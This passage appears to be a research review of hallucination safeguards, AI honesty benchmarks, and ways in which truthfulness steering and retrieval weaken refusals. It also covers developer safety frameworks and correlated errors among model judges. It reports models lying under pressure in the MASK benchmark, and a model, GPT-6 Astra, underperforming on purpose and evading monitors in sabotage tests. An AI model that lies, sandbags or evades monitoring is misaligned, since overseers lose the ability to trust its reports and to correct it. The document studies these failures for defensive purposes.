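confidence = max |m(c)| over all critical conditions c

If the ruling's existence has a margin of 0.95 and its current validity has a margin of 0.02, the overall confidence is 0.95 because it uses the largest margin. Using the smallest would reveal the lack of evidence that the ruling is still valid.

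If the evidence supports every critical condition, the system delivers the answer with links to the passages. If evidence is missing, it searches again, for example for later decisions that cite the 2011 ruling. If a source contradicts a claim, the generator rewrites that claim and the checker tests the new version. If these attempts fail, the system abstains, though it can still tell the lawyer that it found a ruling but could not confirm its validity. It might pass the question to a person if two appeals courts disagree.

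Finally, the system logs its queries, the passages, the draft and every verdict. The log shows whether the search missed a ruling or the generator misread it, and these failures need different remedies. Răduță and colleagues concede that a log does not prevent hallucinations. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, build their framework for the Canadian bank CIBC around diagnosing the causes of errors. For instance, they note that retraining a model is an inefficient way to correct outdated facts when retrieval could supply current ones.

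### Four designs and their tests

Besides HALO, three published designs combine several safeguards. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) presents Wildflare GuardRail, which screens questions for harmful content, grounds them in documents and repairs hallucinated answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain with an automatic gate. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) presents CHARM, which checks for errors that spread from one step of a search to the next.

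The table compares how their makers tested them. An ablation removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes.

| Design | Who ran the test | Test | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildflare GuardRail (Han and colleagues) | Two universities and the company TensorOpera AI | Each module scored separately, with repair tested on 100 records | None |
| Composite abstention (Hintsanen) | One researcher at NEXUS Laboratory, Finland | 50 handmade items and 100 questions without any source text | Each part alone and both together |
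| CHARM (Mishra) | One researcher at the University of North Dakota | 1,500 runs with planted errors and 50 natural failures | Six configurations on one dataset |
| HALO (Răduță and colleagues) | The vendor, FlowX.AI | 2,700 labelled responses, using two kinds of check | Two checks alone and averaged, but not the six layers |

None of these tests measures how often a complete system that combines retrieval, checking and abstention gives real users a false answer. The HALO paper describes a fictional insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 28 to 8 percent, figures that Răduță and colleagues call illustrative.

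### What a second safeguard adds

The composite abstention experiment comes closest to a clean test of combination, because it tries each part alone. The gate computes a support deficit S from three signals:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is the overlap between the answers to the original and a reworded question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks an answer if S is above 0.55, which means A + P + C is below 1.35. The combined system abstains if the model declines or the gate blocks the answer.

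Hintsanen wrote 50 items in five groups of ten, including answerable questions, questions whose text did not contain the answer, and questions with two conflicting sources. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model hallucinated.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

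With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached zero hallucinations, and adding the gate prevented one more error in 50 items for GPT-3.5-turbo. Hintsanen nevertheless concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The paper states that a larger replication would count against the design if the combination did no better than the instruction alone, which was already the case for two of the three models on the small test.

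The two parts fail on different items. When sources conflicted, the gate let through seven of ten wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The model had picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words from the text, so all three signals looked good. The instruction caught all of these cases, but it also made both models decline one of the ten answerable questions, which the gate would have let through. A system that blocks an answer whenever either part would block it has the false alarms of both, so the combination declined that question too.

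The gate helped most in the second test, which used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no source text. When instructed to abstain, GPT-3.5-turbo did so on only 62 questions, and adding the gate raised this to 100. But C is zero when there is no text, which makes a block much more likely, and the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The test therefore shows that the gate can make a model abstain, but not whether it can separate good answers from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions with the instruction alone and on 98 with both safeguards. The gate can only block answers, so the two additional answers must reflect random variation between runs. The one-item gain on the first test could have the same cause.

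The combination also needs about 22 model calls per question. All three models date from before 2025, and if newer models more reliably abstain when instructed to, the gate would add less.

The HALO experiment combines two checks of very different strength: a program that searches the source for values in the answer, and a model judge. In a worked example, the program gives 30 percent of the score for an exact match, 40 percent for a match next to the right label, and 15 percent each for a valid format and a plausible size. If the document lists a total of €1,234.56, a correct extraction scores 1.00, while €1,243.56, with two digits swapped, scores 0.30.

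Răduță and colleagues ran a simplified version of the program and two different judges on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. The program's AUROC was 64.0 percent, and the judges' were 84.6 and 84.3. Averaging the program's score with a judge's made little difference. AUROC fell slightly, to 84.1 and 83.7, while average precision, which gives more weight to the responses ranked as most suspicious, rose by about one point in both cases.

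The program did best on texts written from structured records, where a correct figure has to appear in the source. On free-text answers to questions, only 21 percent of the responses it flagged contained a hallucination. For the lawyer, such a program could confirm that a quotation appears in a ruling, but not that the court meant it the way the answer claims. Răduță and colleagues suggest blocking an answer when either check flags it, or learning how much weight to give each check, but have not tested these rules. Both checks belong to HALO's verification layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining that layer with the others.

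### Errors that spread through a search

In agentic search, later steps can compound an early mistake. The lawyer's first search might return a ruling about a shop lease. The model notes the rule without the word "shop", looks for decisions that apply it, finds several more about shops, and reports that the courts are unanimous. Each step follows from the one before, so a checker that compares only neighbouring steps finds nothing wrong. Mishra calls this a cascading hallucination and distinguishes four ways it can start: a false document, a wrong inference, manipulated data, or a tentative finding that later steps treat as certain.

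CHARM runs three detectors alongside the search. One compares the output of each step with the evidence retrieved at the start, another tracks whether the meaning drifts between steps, and the third watches for unexplained rises in confidence. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, and CHARM intervenes when

0.4 × (evidence score) + 0.4 × (drift score) + 0.2 × (confidence score) ≥ 0.55

CHARM's response depends on where the error appears. For errors in the first two steps, it searches again. Later, if the evidence and drift detectors both react strongly, a different model checks the claim against a fixed copy of Wikipedia without seeing the first model's reasoning. For other errors in the last two steps, CHARM returns to the last sound step and repeats the work from there. When the system is confidently wrong, CHARM sends the case to a person.

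Under this formula no detector can trigger an intervention alone, because none can contribute more than 0.4. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but a problem that only one detector flags goes uncorrected. This weakens the idea that each layer handles problems the others miss. Confidence that rises without reason is the clearest case, because the detector for it can contribute at most 0.2.

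To test CHARM, Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs on multi-step questions. Some errors, for example, were made by swapping the top document for a false one or deleting words such as "possibly". CHARM detected 89.4 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 5.3 percent of clean runs. RAGAS, which checks answers against retrieved documents, detected 41.7 percent, and a model reviewing its own final answer detected 12.8 percent.

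In the ablation on the HotpotQA question set, the evidence detector alone found 61.2 percent of the errors. Adding the drift detector raised this to 79.4 percent, and adding the confidence detector raised it to 86.1 percent. The complete system found 92.5 percent, with a false alarm rate of 5.3 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the evidence detector alone. The final 6.4 points are harder to explain than the earlier gains, because the only part added at that stage combines the three scores and detects nothing itself. The single-detector results must also come from a different decision rule, since one detector can never reach 0.55.

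Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 HotpotQA runs that had gone wrong without planted errors, and it flagged 38 of them. The other 12 went wrong only in the final step, when the model wrote its answer. Catching errors of that kind would still require a check on the finished answer.

### Repairs that introduce errors

Blocking a false answer protects the lawyer, but repairing it would also give her a usable answer. In Wildflare GuardRail, a small model judges whether an answer contains a hallucination and explains what is wrong, and a second model uses the explanation to rewrite the answer. The first model was right on 78 percent of its test examples. The second model fixed 80.7 percent of the hallucinated answers it received, according to a detector from Vectara. Han and colleagues mention a sample of 100 records, but 80.7 percent of 100 is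 not a whole number, so the percentage must refer to a different total.

The second model worked from the first model's explanations, but Han and colleagues give no combined figure for the two. If the first caught 78 percent of hallucinations, a rough estimate based on its accuracy, and the second fixed 80.7 percent of those, the system would repair about 63 percent of all hallucinations. The test also does not show what the second model does to a correct answer that the first has wrongly flagged.

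Masimov and colleagues measured such damage. They wrote 160 cardiology questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports, and had a practising doctor review them all. GPT-5.4 answered without retrieval, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The system rewrote rejected claims and checked them again. They ran each question three times under each of four search configurations, for 1,920 results.

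People then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected in the first round and found that fewer than half were hallucinations. After the repairs, the final answers contained 76 rejected claims. Of these, 27 were correct, and the repair step had introduced 17 of the other 49.

The system still did more good than harm, reducing hallucinated content roughly tenfold. Masimov and colleagues put genuine errors in the final answers at 1.7 percent, but when the doctor reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted, the estimated error rate was 3.2 percent. The lower figure therefore probably leaves out errors that the checker missed. This test is more realistic than those of the four designs because it uses clinical cases and human review of the finished answers. The team also had less reason to favor the method, which other researchers had proposed.

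### Removing one part at a time

Ablations of other systems mostly support using a separate checker, although each system's own developers ran them. *EduGuard* (2026) is a programming tutor that answers from course material. Removing its checker nearly doubled hallucinations, and letting the generator check itself worked less well than using a separate model. A strict threshold gave the fewest hallucinations but rejected too many acceptable answers.

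In *VeriSim* (2026), which simulates patients for testing medical AI, adding a checker that consults a medical database reduced hallucinations from about 24 percent to 6.7 percent, even though the checker used the same underlying model as the generator. Splitting the output into claims also helps. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of several models working in sequence, removing this step raised the hallucination score from 0.272 to 0.338.

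Retrieval can matter much more than the checks around it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety system for small models, answered 69.0 percent of 400 reading questions exactly right. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails reached 65.5 percent, and the model without retrieval only 5.0 percent. SAFESHIELD's answers also agreed with their documents more often than NeMo's did (89.5 against 82.0 percent). Both systems always had the right passage among their top three search results, but a lawyer using such a system could not count on that.

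Chen and colleagues report the largest effect of verification, from a system they entered in a 2025 contest run by Meta. The system wrote one answer with retrieved passages and one without, compared the two, and then checked the answer based on retrieval again. With retrieval but no verification, 62.5 percent of its answers were hallucinations. The full system hallucinated on 2.88 percent of the questions but answered only 14.42 percent correctly, so it declined about 83 percent.

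The contest deducted a point for each error, which rewarded this caution, and the team came third in one of the three tasks. The full system's rates correspond to about 11.5 points per hundred questions. Without verification, at most 37.5 percent of the answers could have been correct, for a score of −25 at best. Even then, the full system scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points. A lawyer who cites a false precedent in a court filing loses far more than that, but with the full system she would still have to answer most of her questions herself.

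## The case that these are different problems

A layered system that protects the lawyer from false citations may still fail against a model that deliberately misleads her. Some of its safeguards may also make a model more willing to help with a crime. Both concerns are reasons not to treat hallucination and unsafe behaviour as one problem with one remedy. They come from separate studies, none of which argues that training, retrieval and oversight should be developed entirely separately.

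### Models that err and models that lie

A model hallucinates when it lacks the correct answer, and lies when it has the correct answer but gives another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by comparing what a model states (S), what it believes (B) and what is true (T). The model is inaccurate if B ≠ T, and it lies if S ≠ B and it intends its audience to accept S. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so the paper defines a belief by behaviour, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to mislead.

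Suppose a property company instructs its tenant chatbot to discourage legal claims. A tenant asks whether the company can evict her for paying rent late, even though it accepted the payment. If the model correctly believes the company cannot evict her but tells her it can, the model is lying. If it wrongly believes the company can evict her and says so, it is honest but inaccurate. If it has that wrong belief but tells her the company cannot evict her, it is lying, but a fact-checker would find no fault with the answer because it is true.

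MASK has 1,500 examples, each with a factual proposition, the correct answer and a prompt that pressures the model to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, such as asking the model to make up statistics or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. After the model answers under pressure, the researchers ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A judge model extracts the position in each response, and a program compares these positions. If the neutral answers disagree, the program records that the model has no belief and does not count a lie.

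Ten well-known models lied on between 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently and so have more beliefs to contradict.

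These models date from early 2025 or before. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored better than any other Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. That would fit Ren and colleagues' conclusion that differences in honesty come from design choices and fine-tuning more than from scale. Their test also covers only a mild form of deceit. The prompts give the model a motive to lie, so many of the lies are closer to following instructions than to carrying out a hidden plan.

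Lies and guesses also have to be detected differently. The agreement check on SimpleQA catches many guesses because they vary, but a model under constant pressure can tell the same lie every time. The comparison in MASK would detect that lie, but it does not flag a false belief that the model holds consistently, and it excludes the varying answers that suggest a guess. Each method covers cases that the other misses, which is a reason to use both.

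Search helps only when a model lacks information. The tenants' chatbot already has that information, and giving it a copy of the ruling would not override its instructions. A checker that compares the finished answer with the ruling could catch both lies and mistakes, because the comparison does not depend on why the model wrote the sentence. Deception is therefore a stronger argument against relying on retrieval or abstention than against checking answers.

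Deceit is still harder to check than error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. A model that makes an honest mistake doesn't try to hide it, so a miss rate measured on hallucinations may be far too low for a model that tries to avoid detection. Debate is one attempt to deal with this problem.

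Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, define hallucination as false output from a model that has access to the correct facts. This kind of error is neither ignorance, since the model has access to the truth, nor deceit, since it has no intention to mislead. The paper's experiments suggest that correcting such errors can weaken other safeguards inside the model.

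### When truthfulness weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens to these refusals when a model becomes more truthful. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and two published methods that change its activations while it answers. ITI strengthens attention heads associated with true statements, and TruthX pushes the activations in a direction that a separate network has learned to associate with truth. Both methods improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA but also made it comply with more of the harmful prompts in two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

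The team then built its own direction by training a very small add-on to the model on TruthfulQA questions with wrong answers. They applied the add-on in reverse to push the model away from such answers. The table shows the results at increasing strengths. All values are percentages, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
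|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

A push of strength 2 raised the TruthfulQA score by about one point and slightly reduced safety. The larger gains came with a collapse in refusals. But a strong push in any direction can disturb a model, so a comparison with an equally strong push in a random direction would show how much of the damage is specific to truth.

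The steering may also have made the model more willing to answer rather than more truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a question about race and crime that the ordinary model refuses to answer. The response they label truthful gives crime rates for six groups, all ending in 44.6 or 44.9. Real statistics are unlikely to follow this pattern, so the model probably made the figures up.

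Their own explanation is that some attention heads affect both behaviours. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of a wrong answer and of a right answer fell:

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

A head with a positive C supports the wrong answer. Repeating the procedure on harmful requests, with a refusal and a harmful reply in place of the two answers, showed a notable overlap between the heads that support hallucination and those that support refusal. Suppressing the 20 heads with the greatest overlap made the model comply with more harmful requests. This confirms that these heads matter for refusal, but a gain in truthfulness need not involve them.

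Information about truth and refusal can share a head and still occupy different directions within it. To find these directions, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. They kept the features connected with refusal but not with hallucination and called the space that these span S. Each step of further training changes the model by some update g. The method removes the part of g that lies in S:

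g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here Π(g) is the projection of g onto S, so the model can learn its new task without disturbing the features that support refusal.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried this while training the model on commonsense questions, and compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. The model complied with 0.8 percent of AdvBench prompts before training, 2.9 percent after LoRA and 0.6 percent after the new method. The new method raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 67.2 to 75.1 percent, slightly less than LoRA did (76.4). When the team added harmful examples equal to a tenth of the data, the model complied with 55.2 percent of AdvBench prompts after LoRA and 4.0 percent after the new method.

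Mahmoud and colleagues overstate their method's accuracy gain over plain fine-tuning. They report a gain of 19 points, based on an average of 56.15 percent for plain fine-tuning, but the seven scores they publish for it average 68.7 percent, so the gain is about 6 points.

The trade-off therefore looks at least partly avoidable. But the new method protected refusals during training on commonsense questions, and it raised scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by less than two points. It is not yet known whether ITI or TruthX could keep their larger gains without weakening refusals. These interventions also push a model towards better answers rather than towards saying "I don't know", so training that rewards abstention may not weaken refusals in the same way.

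### Documents and harmful requests

Retrieval can interfere with refusals too. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. The documents were five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, found by keyword search, and the prompt told the model to use only these. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

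The retrieved documents account for little of this, since only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, according to two judge models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
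| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe responses that models gave when supplied with harmless documents. The models sometimes put the documents' information to a harmful use. For example, one used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. Others ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from memory. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, does not carry over well to summarizing documents.

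Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) narrow this finding in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They chose the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the result. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated harmless documents.

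All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more often. For example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but with related documents it replied that they lacked the information and then answered anyway. Unrelated documents made every model safer, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect.

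The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if both judges flagged it, so some documents they counted as harmless may have held part of an answer.

When the documents contain the answer to a harmful question, good retrieval makes a model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4 percent of the harmful questions correctly from memory and 41.3 percent with the right document, while Qwen went from 15.9 to 82.9 percent. By the standards of retrieval research, these models succeeded, because they found the relevant passage and reported it faithfully. A legal database carries a similar risk, since court opinions often explain how a fraud or a burglary worked.

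Retrieval also makes it harder to tell abstention from refusal. When given unrelated documents, models often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous. Such a reply offers no protection once a search finds a document with the information. Similarly, Gemma-7B seemed safe in the earlier study partly because it read documents poorly. It answered only 42.5 percent of harmless questions correctly, while every other model answered at least 63.6 percent correctly.

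A model can read documents well without becoming dangerous. Among the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, those that did best on harmless questions with documents tended to answer fewer harmful ones correctly (a correlation of −0.70), although five models are too few to establish a trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also read documents well and stayed nearly as safe as it was without them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the filters that products usually add before and after the model. A filter that blocks harmful answers is a kind of checker, so adding one might make up for the safety lost through retrieval.

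### Accuracy in developers' safety documents

A further argument for treating these problems separately is that developers already do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that industries such as aviation rely on safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines as steps towards such cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' three parts as training models to act as intended, containing them, and monitoring what they do. Making a model's answers true is not one of the three parts, and the guidelines do not cover deployment, when users would encounter false answers.

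None of the seven points in OpenAI's overview for Astra concerns factual accuracy. They cover topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to bypass refusals, and monitoring. The overview summarizes a longer system card, and OpenAI does study hallucination, so the omission reflects its launch priorities rather than a lack of interest.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the criteria behind such priorities. The company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An invented legal precedent is plausible and measurable, but it does far less harm than that, and a court can usually correct it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers only catastrophic and systemic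 risks, as Californian and European law define them.

These criteria exclude most hallucinations because they cause too little harm. They do not imply that false answers and dangerous actions have different causes or need different tools. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

Developers have not settled on treating these problems as separate, and Anthropic groups them differently. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it evaluates hallucination together with honesty as part of the alignment assessment. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, honesty here includes calibration and not creating false impressions. *Section 4a*, from the same third-party summary, reports that the assessment also found less than half as much deceptive behaviour as in Claude Opus 4.6.

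Factual accuracy also matters to the safety argument when models do safety work. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines suggest that AI agents help clean training data, which people also review. If an agent wrongly reports that a dataset is clean, any safety case that relies on the report rests on a factual error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) judges a monitor by how reliably it can detect "mistakes or unsafe behavior". OpenAI also combines several layers of protection, as the layered systems for hallucination do, but its layers mainly limit harmful actions.

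A safety case also depends on how people will use the system. A safety case for a legal research tool would have to address invented precedents, but one for an isolated training run could leave them out.

### One correction for both failures

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) reject the separation in *ARREST*. They argue that false and unsafe output both come from "representational misalignment", a difference between a model's activations and those of a reference that behaves as desired.

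ARREST corrects this difference while the model runs. For each layer of the model, a probe learns to distinguish the model's activations from the reference, and the team chooses the layer where the probe does best. A small network, the regulator, then learns to rewrite the activations at that layer. It trains against an opponent that tries to distinguish rewritten activations from real reference ones, and it minimizes

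loss = adversarial loss + λ × (mean squared distance to the reference)

The adversarial loss is low when the regulator fools its opponent. λ sets how closely the result must match the reference. For facts, the reference is the same model with the right answer in its prompt. For safety, it is the chat version of the model, which developers trained with human feedback to refuse harmful requests.

Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four question sets, by between 5.9 and 39.1 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B improved from 13.8 to 47.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 21.0 to 26.9 percent, and just having the model reflect on its own answer did slightly better, at 27.8 percent. These figures are approximate because answers were marked correct using an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer.

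The safety results are weaker. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench prompts that each model did not explicitly refuse. For Llama-2, it uses the stronger of two versions of ARREST.

| Model | Base model | Base model with ARREST | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.0 | 46.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 27.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.2 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 78.3 | 49.6 | 28.1 |

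Across four sets of harmful prompts, the chat versions did better than this version of ARREST in 15 of 16 comparisons. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the measure counts stock refusal phrases, which chat models use reliably, while ARREST produces "soft refusals" that explain the problem in other words. A judge model found soft refusals in 80.4 percent of the responses from Llama-2 with ARREST. Up to 19.6 percent may therefore have been harmful, whereas nearly every response from the chat version contained a refusal phrase.

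Stronger results on both tasks would still not prove a common cause, because Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate regulators for facts and for safety, towards different references, and tested each on its own task. They showed only that one method can address two problems. Their definition of misalignment is also so broad that it would cover a model that answers in French when it should answer in English, since its activations would differ from those of one that answers in English. And the regulator for facts targets cases where the model already holds the correct answer, so it cannot supply a ruling that the model was never given.

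Mahmoud and colleagues also found shared components, but in their experiments pushing the model towards truthful answers weakened its refusals, so two behaviours can depend on the same part of a network and still need opposite corrections.

A test of transfer would be more informative. Researchers could train one regulator only on factual questions and measure how often the model then complies with harmful requests. They could train another only on refusals and measure the model's factual accuracy. If one mechanism serves both purposes, each regulator should improve the model's performance on the task it was not trained for, and by more than a random change of the same size to the activations does.

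The MASK benchmark could extend the test to lying. Ren and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-2-13B towards honesty and raised its honesty score by 13.1 points, compared with 8.8 points from an instruction to be truthful. A regulator trained only to correct mistakes should leave that score roughly unchanged if error and deceit have separate mechanisms, and raise it if they share one. Until such tests succeed, a developer who makes a model more truthful needs to measure its refusals again.

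## Do the layers fail independently?

The HALO paper, which describes a system built only to stop hallucinations, multiplies the miss rates of the system's layers to estimate the share of errors that reaches users. This calculation is correct only if the layers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, more will get through.

### What two checks let through

Suppose a system writes 10,000 answers to legal questions, and 1,000 of them are wrong. A model judge and a source comparison each miss 20 percent of the wrong answers. The system blocks an answer if either check objects, so an error escapes only if both miss it. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

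P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 20 percent, this equals 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The judge alone would let 200 errors through.

| Correlation of misses | Errors that escape both checks | Extra errors caught by adding the source comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.375 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 200 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.375 can arise simply because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose both checks catch 600 easy errors, and each misses a random half of the 400 hard ones. Each check misses 200 errors, 100 of which the other also misses. A third check of this kind would leave 50 errors, while multiplying the overall miss rates predicts eight.

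The second check also blocks some right answers. If each check independently blocks 5 percent of them, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, or about 878 of the 9,000 right answers. The judge alone would block 450, so adding the source comparison blocks 428 more. That is 2.7 for each extra error caught if the checks' misses are independent, and 4.3 if the misses have a correlation of 0.375. The total is lower if false alarms are correlated, and it stays at 450 if both checks block the same right answers. An ideal second check would therefore catch the errors the judge misses and block only right answers that the judge already blocks.

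### How researchers measure shared errors

Raw agreement between two models says little, because good models often agree by being right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. A measure called error consistency corrects for this expected overlap of 82 percent:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

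If the models are actually both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, k is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

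Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13.

How often two models give the same wrong answer matters for a checker that answers the question itself and compares the results, because it misses an error only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If it then picks the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, it misses 30 percent of the generator's errors. If it picked among the wrong answers at random, it would miss only 17 percent. These agreement rates do not measure how often two models fail on the same question, so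 they cannot be used as estimates of ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

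effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the 0.02 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli used sentences that people also disagree about, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, whose paired responses have clearer right answers. With a correlation of 0.391, about 103 errors would go undetected in the two-check example. This estimate is rough, because Kohli's figure covers all kinds of error, while the formula needs the correlation between misses on wrong answers.

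Correlated judges can still be useful together. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Both panels combined their judges' votes. If a system instead blocks an answer whenever any judge objects, adding a judge cannot make it miss more errors, but it can cause more false alarms.

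### Better models share more of their errors

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Elliot Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for whether models shared a company or architecture. Both teams mostly used multiple-choice questions, so their results may not apply to long answers with citations.

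Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with reference labels. PKU-SafeRLHF, the second dataset in the table, concerns the safety of responses.

| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
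|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so a second strong judge adds less than its accuracy suggests. But stronger judges also make fewer errors. Based on the average figures in the table, two of these three would both be wrong on about 5 percent of the pairs, compared with about 16 percent for two small open models.

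The cause of the correlation is unclear. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open models' errors, barely changed it on RewardBench. Training small models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in several abstention studies, slightly lowered it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, some of the shared errors may instead be shared disagreements with the reference labels.

### Where the same mistakes come from

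Training text is the most obvious source of shared errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in Rust, a programming language whose packages of reusable code are called crates. It found that 55 percent of the invented modules appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other hallucinated items. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to the same confusions. A checker that relies on memory could share those confusions.

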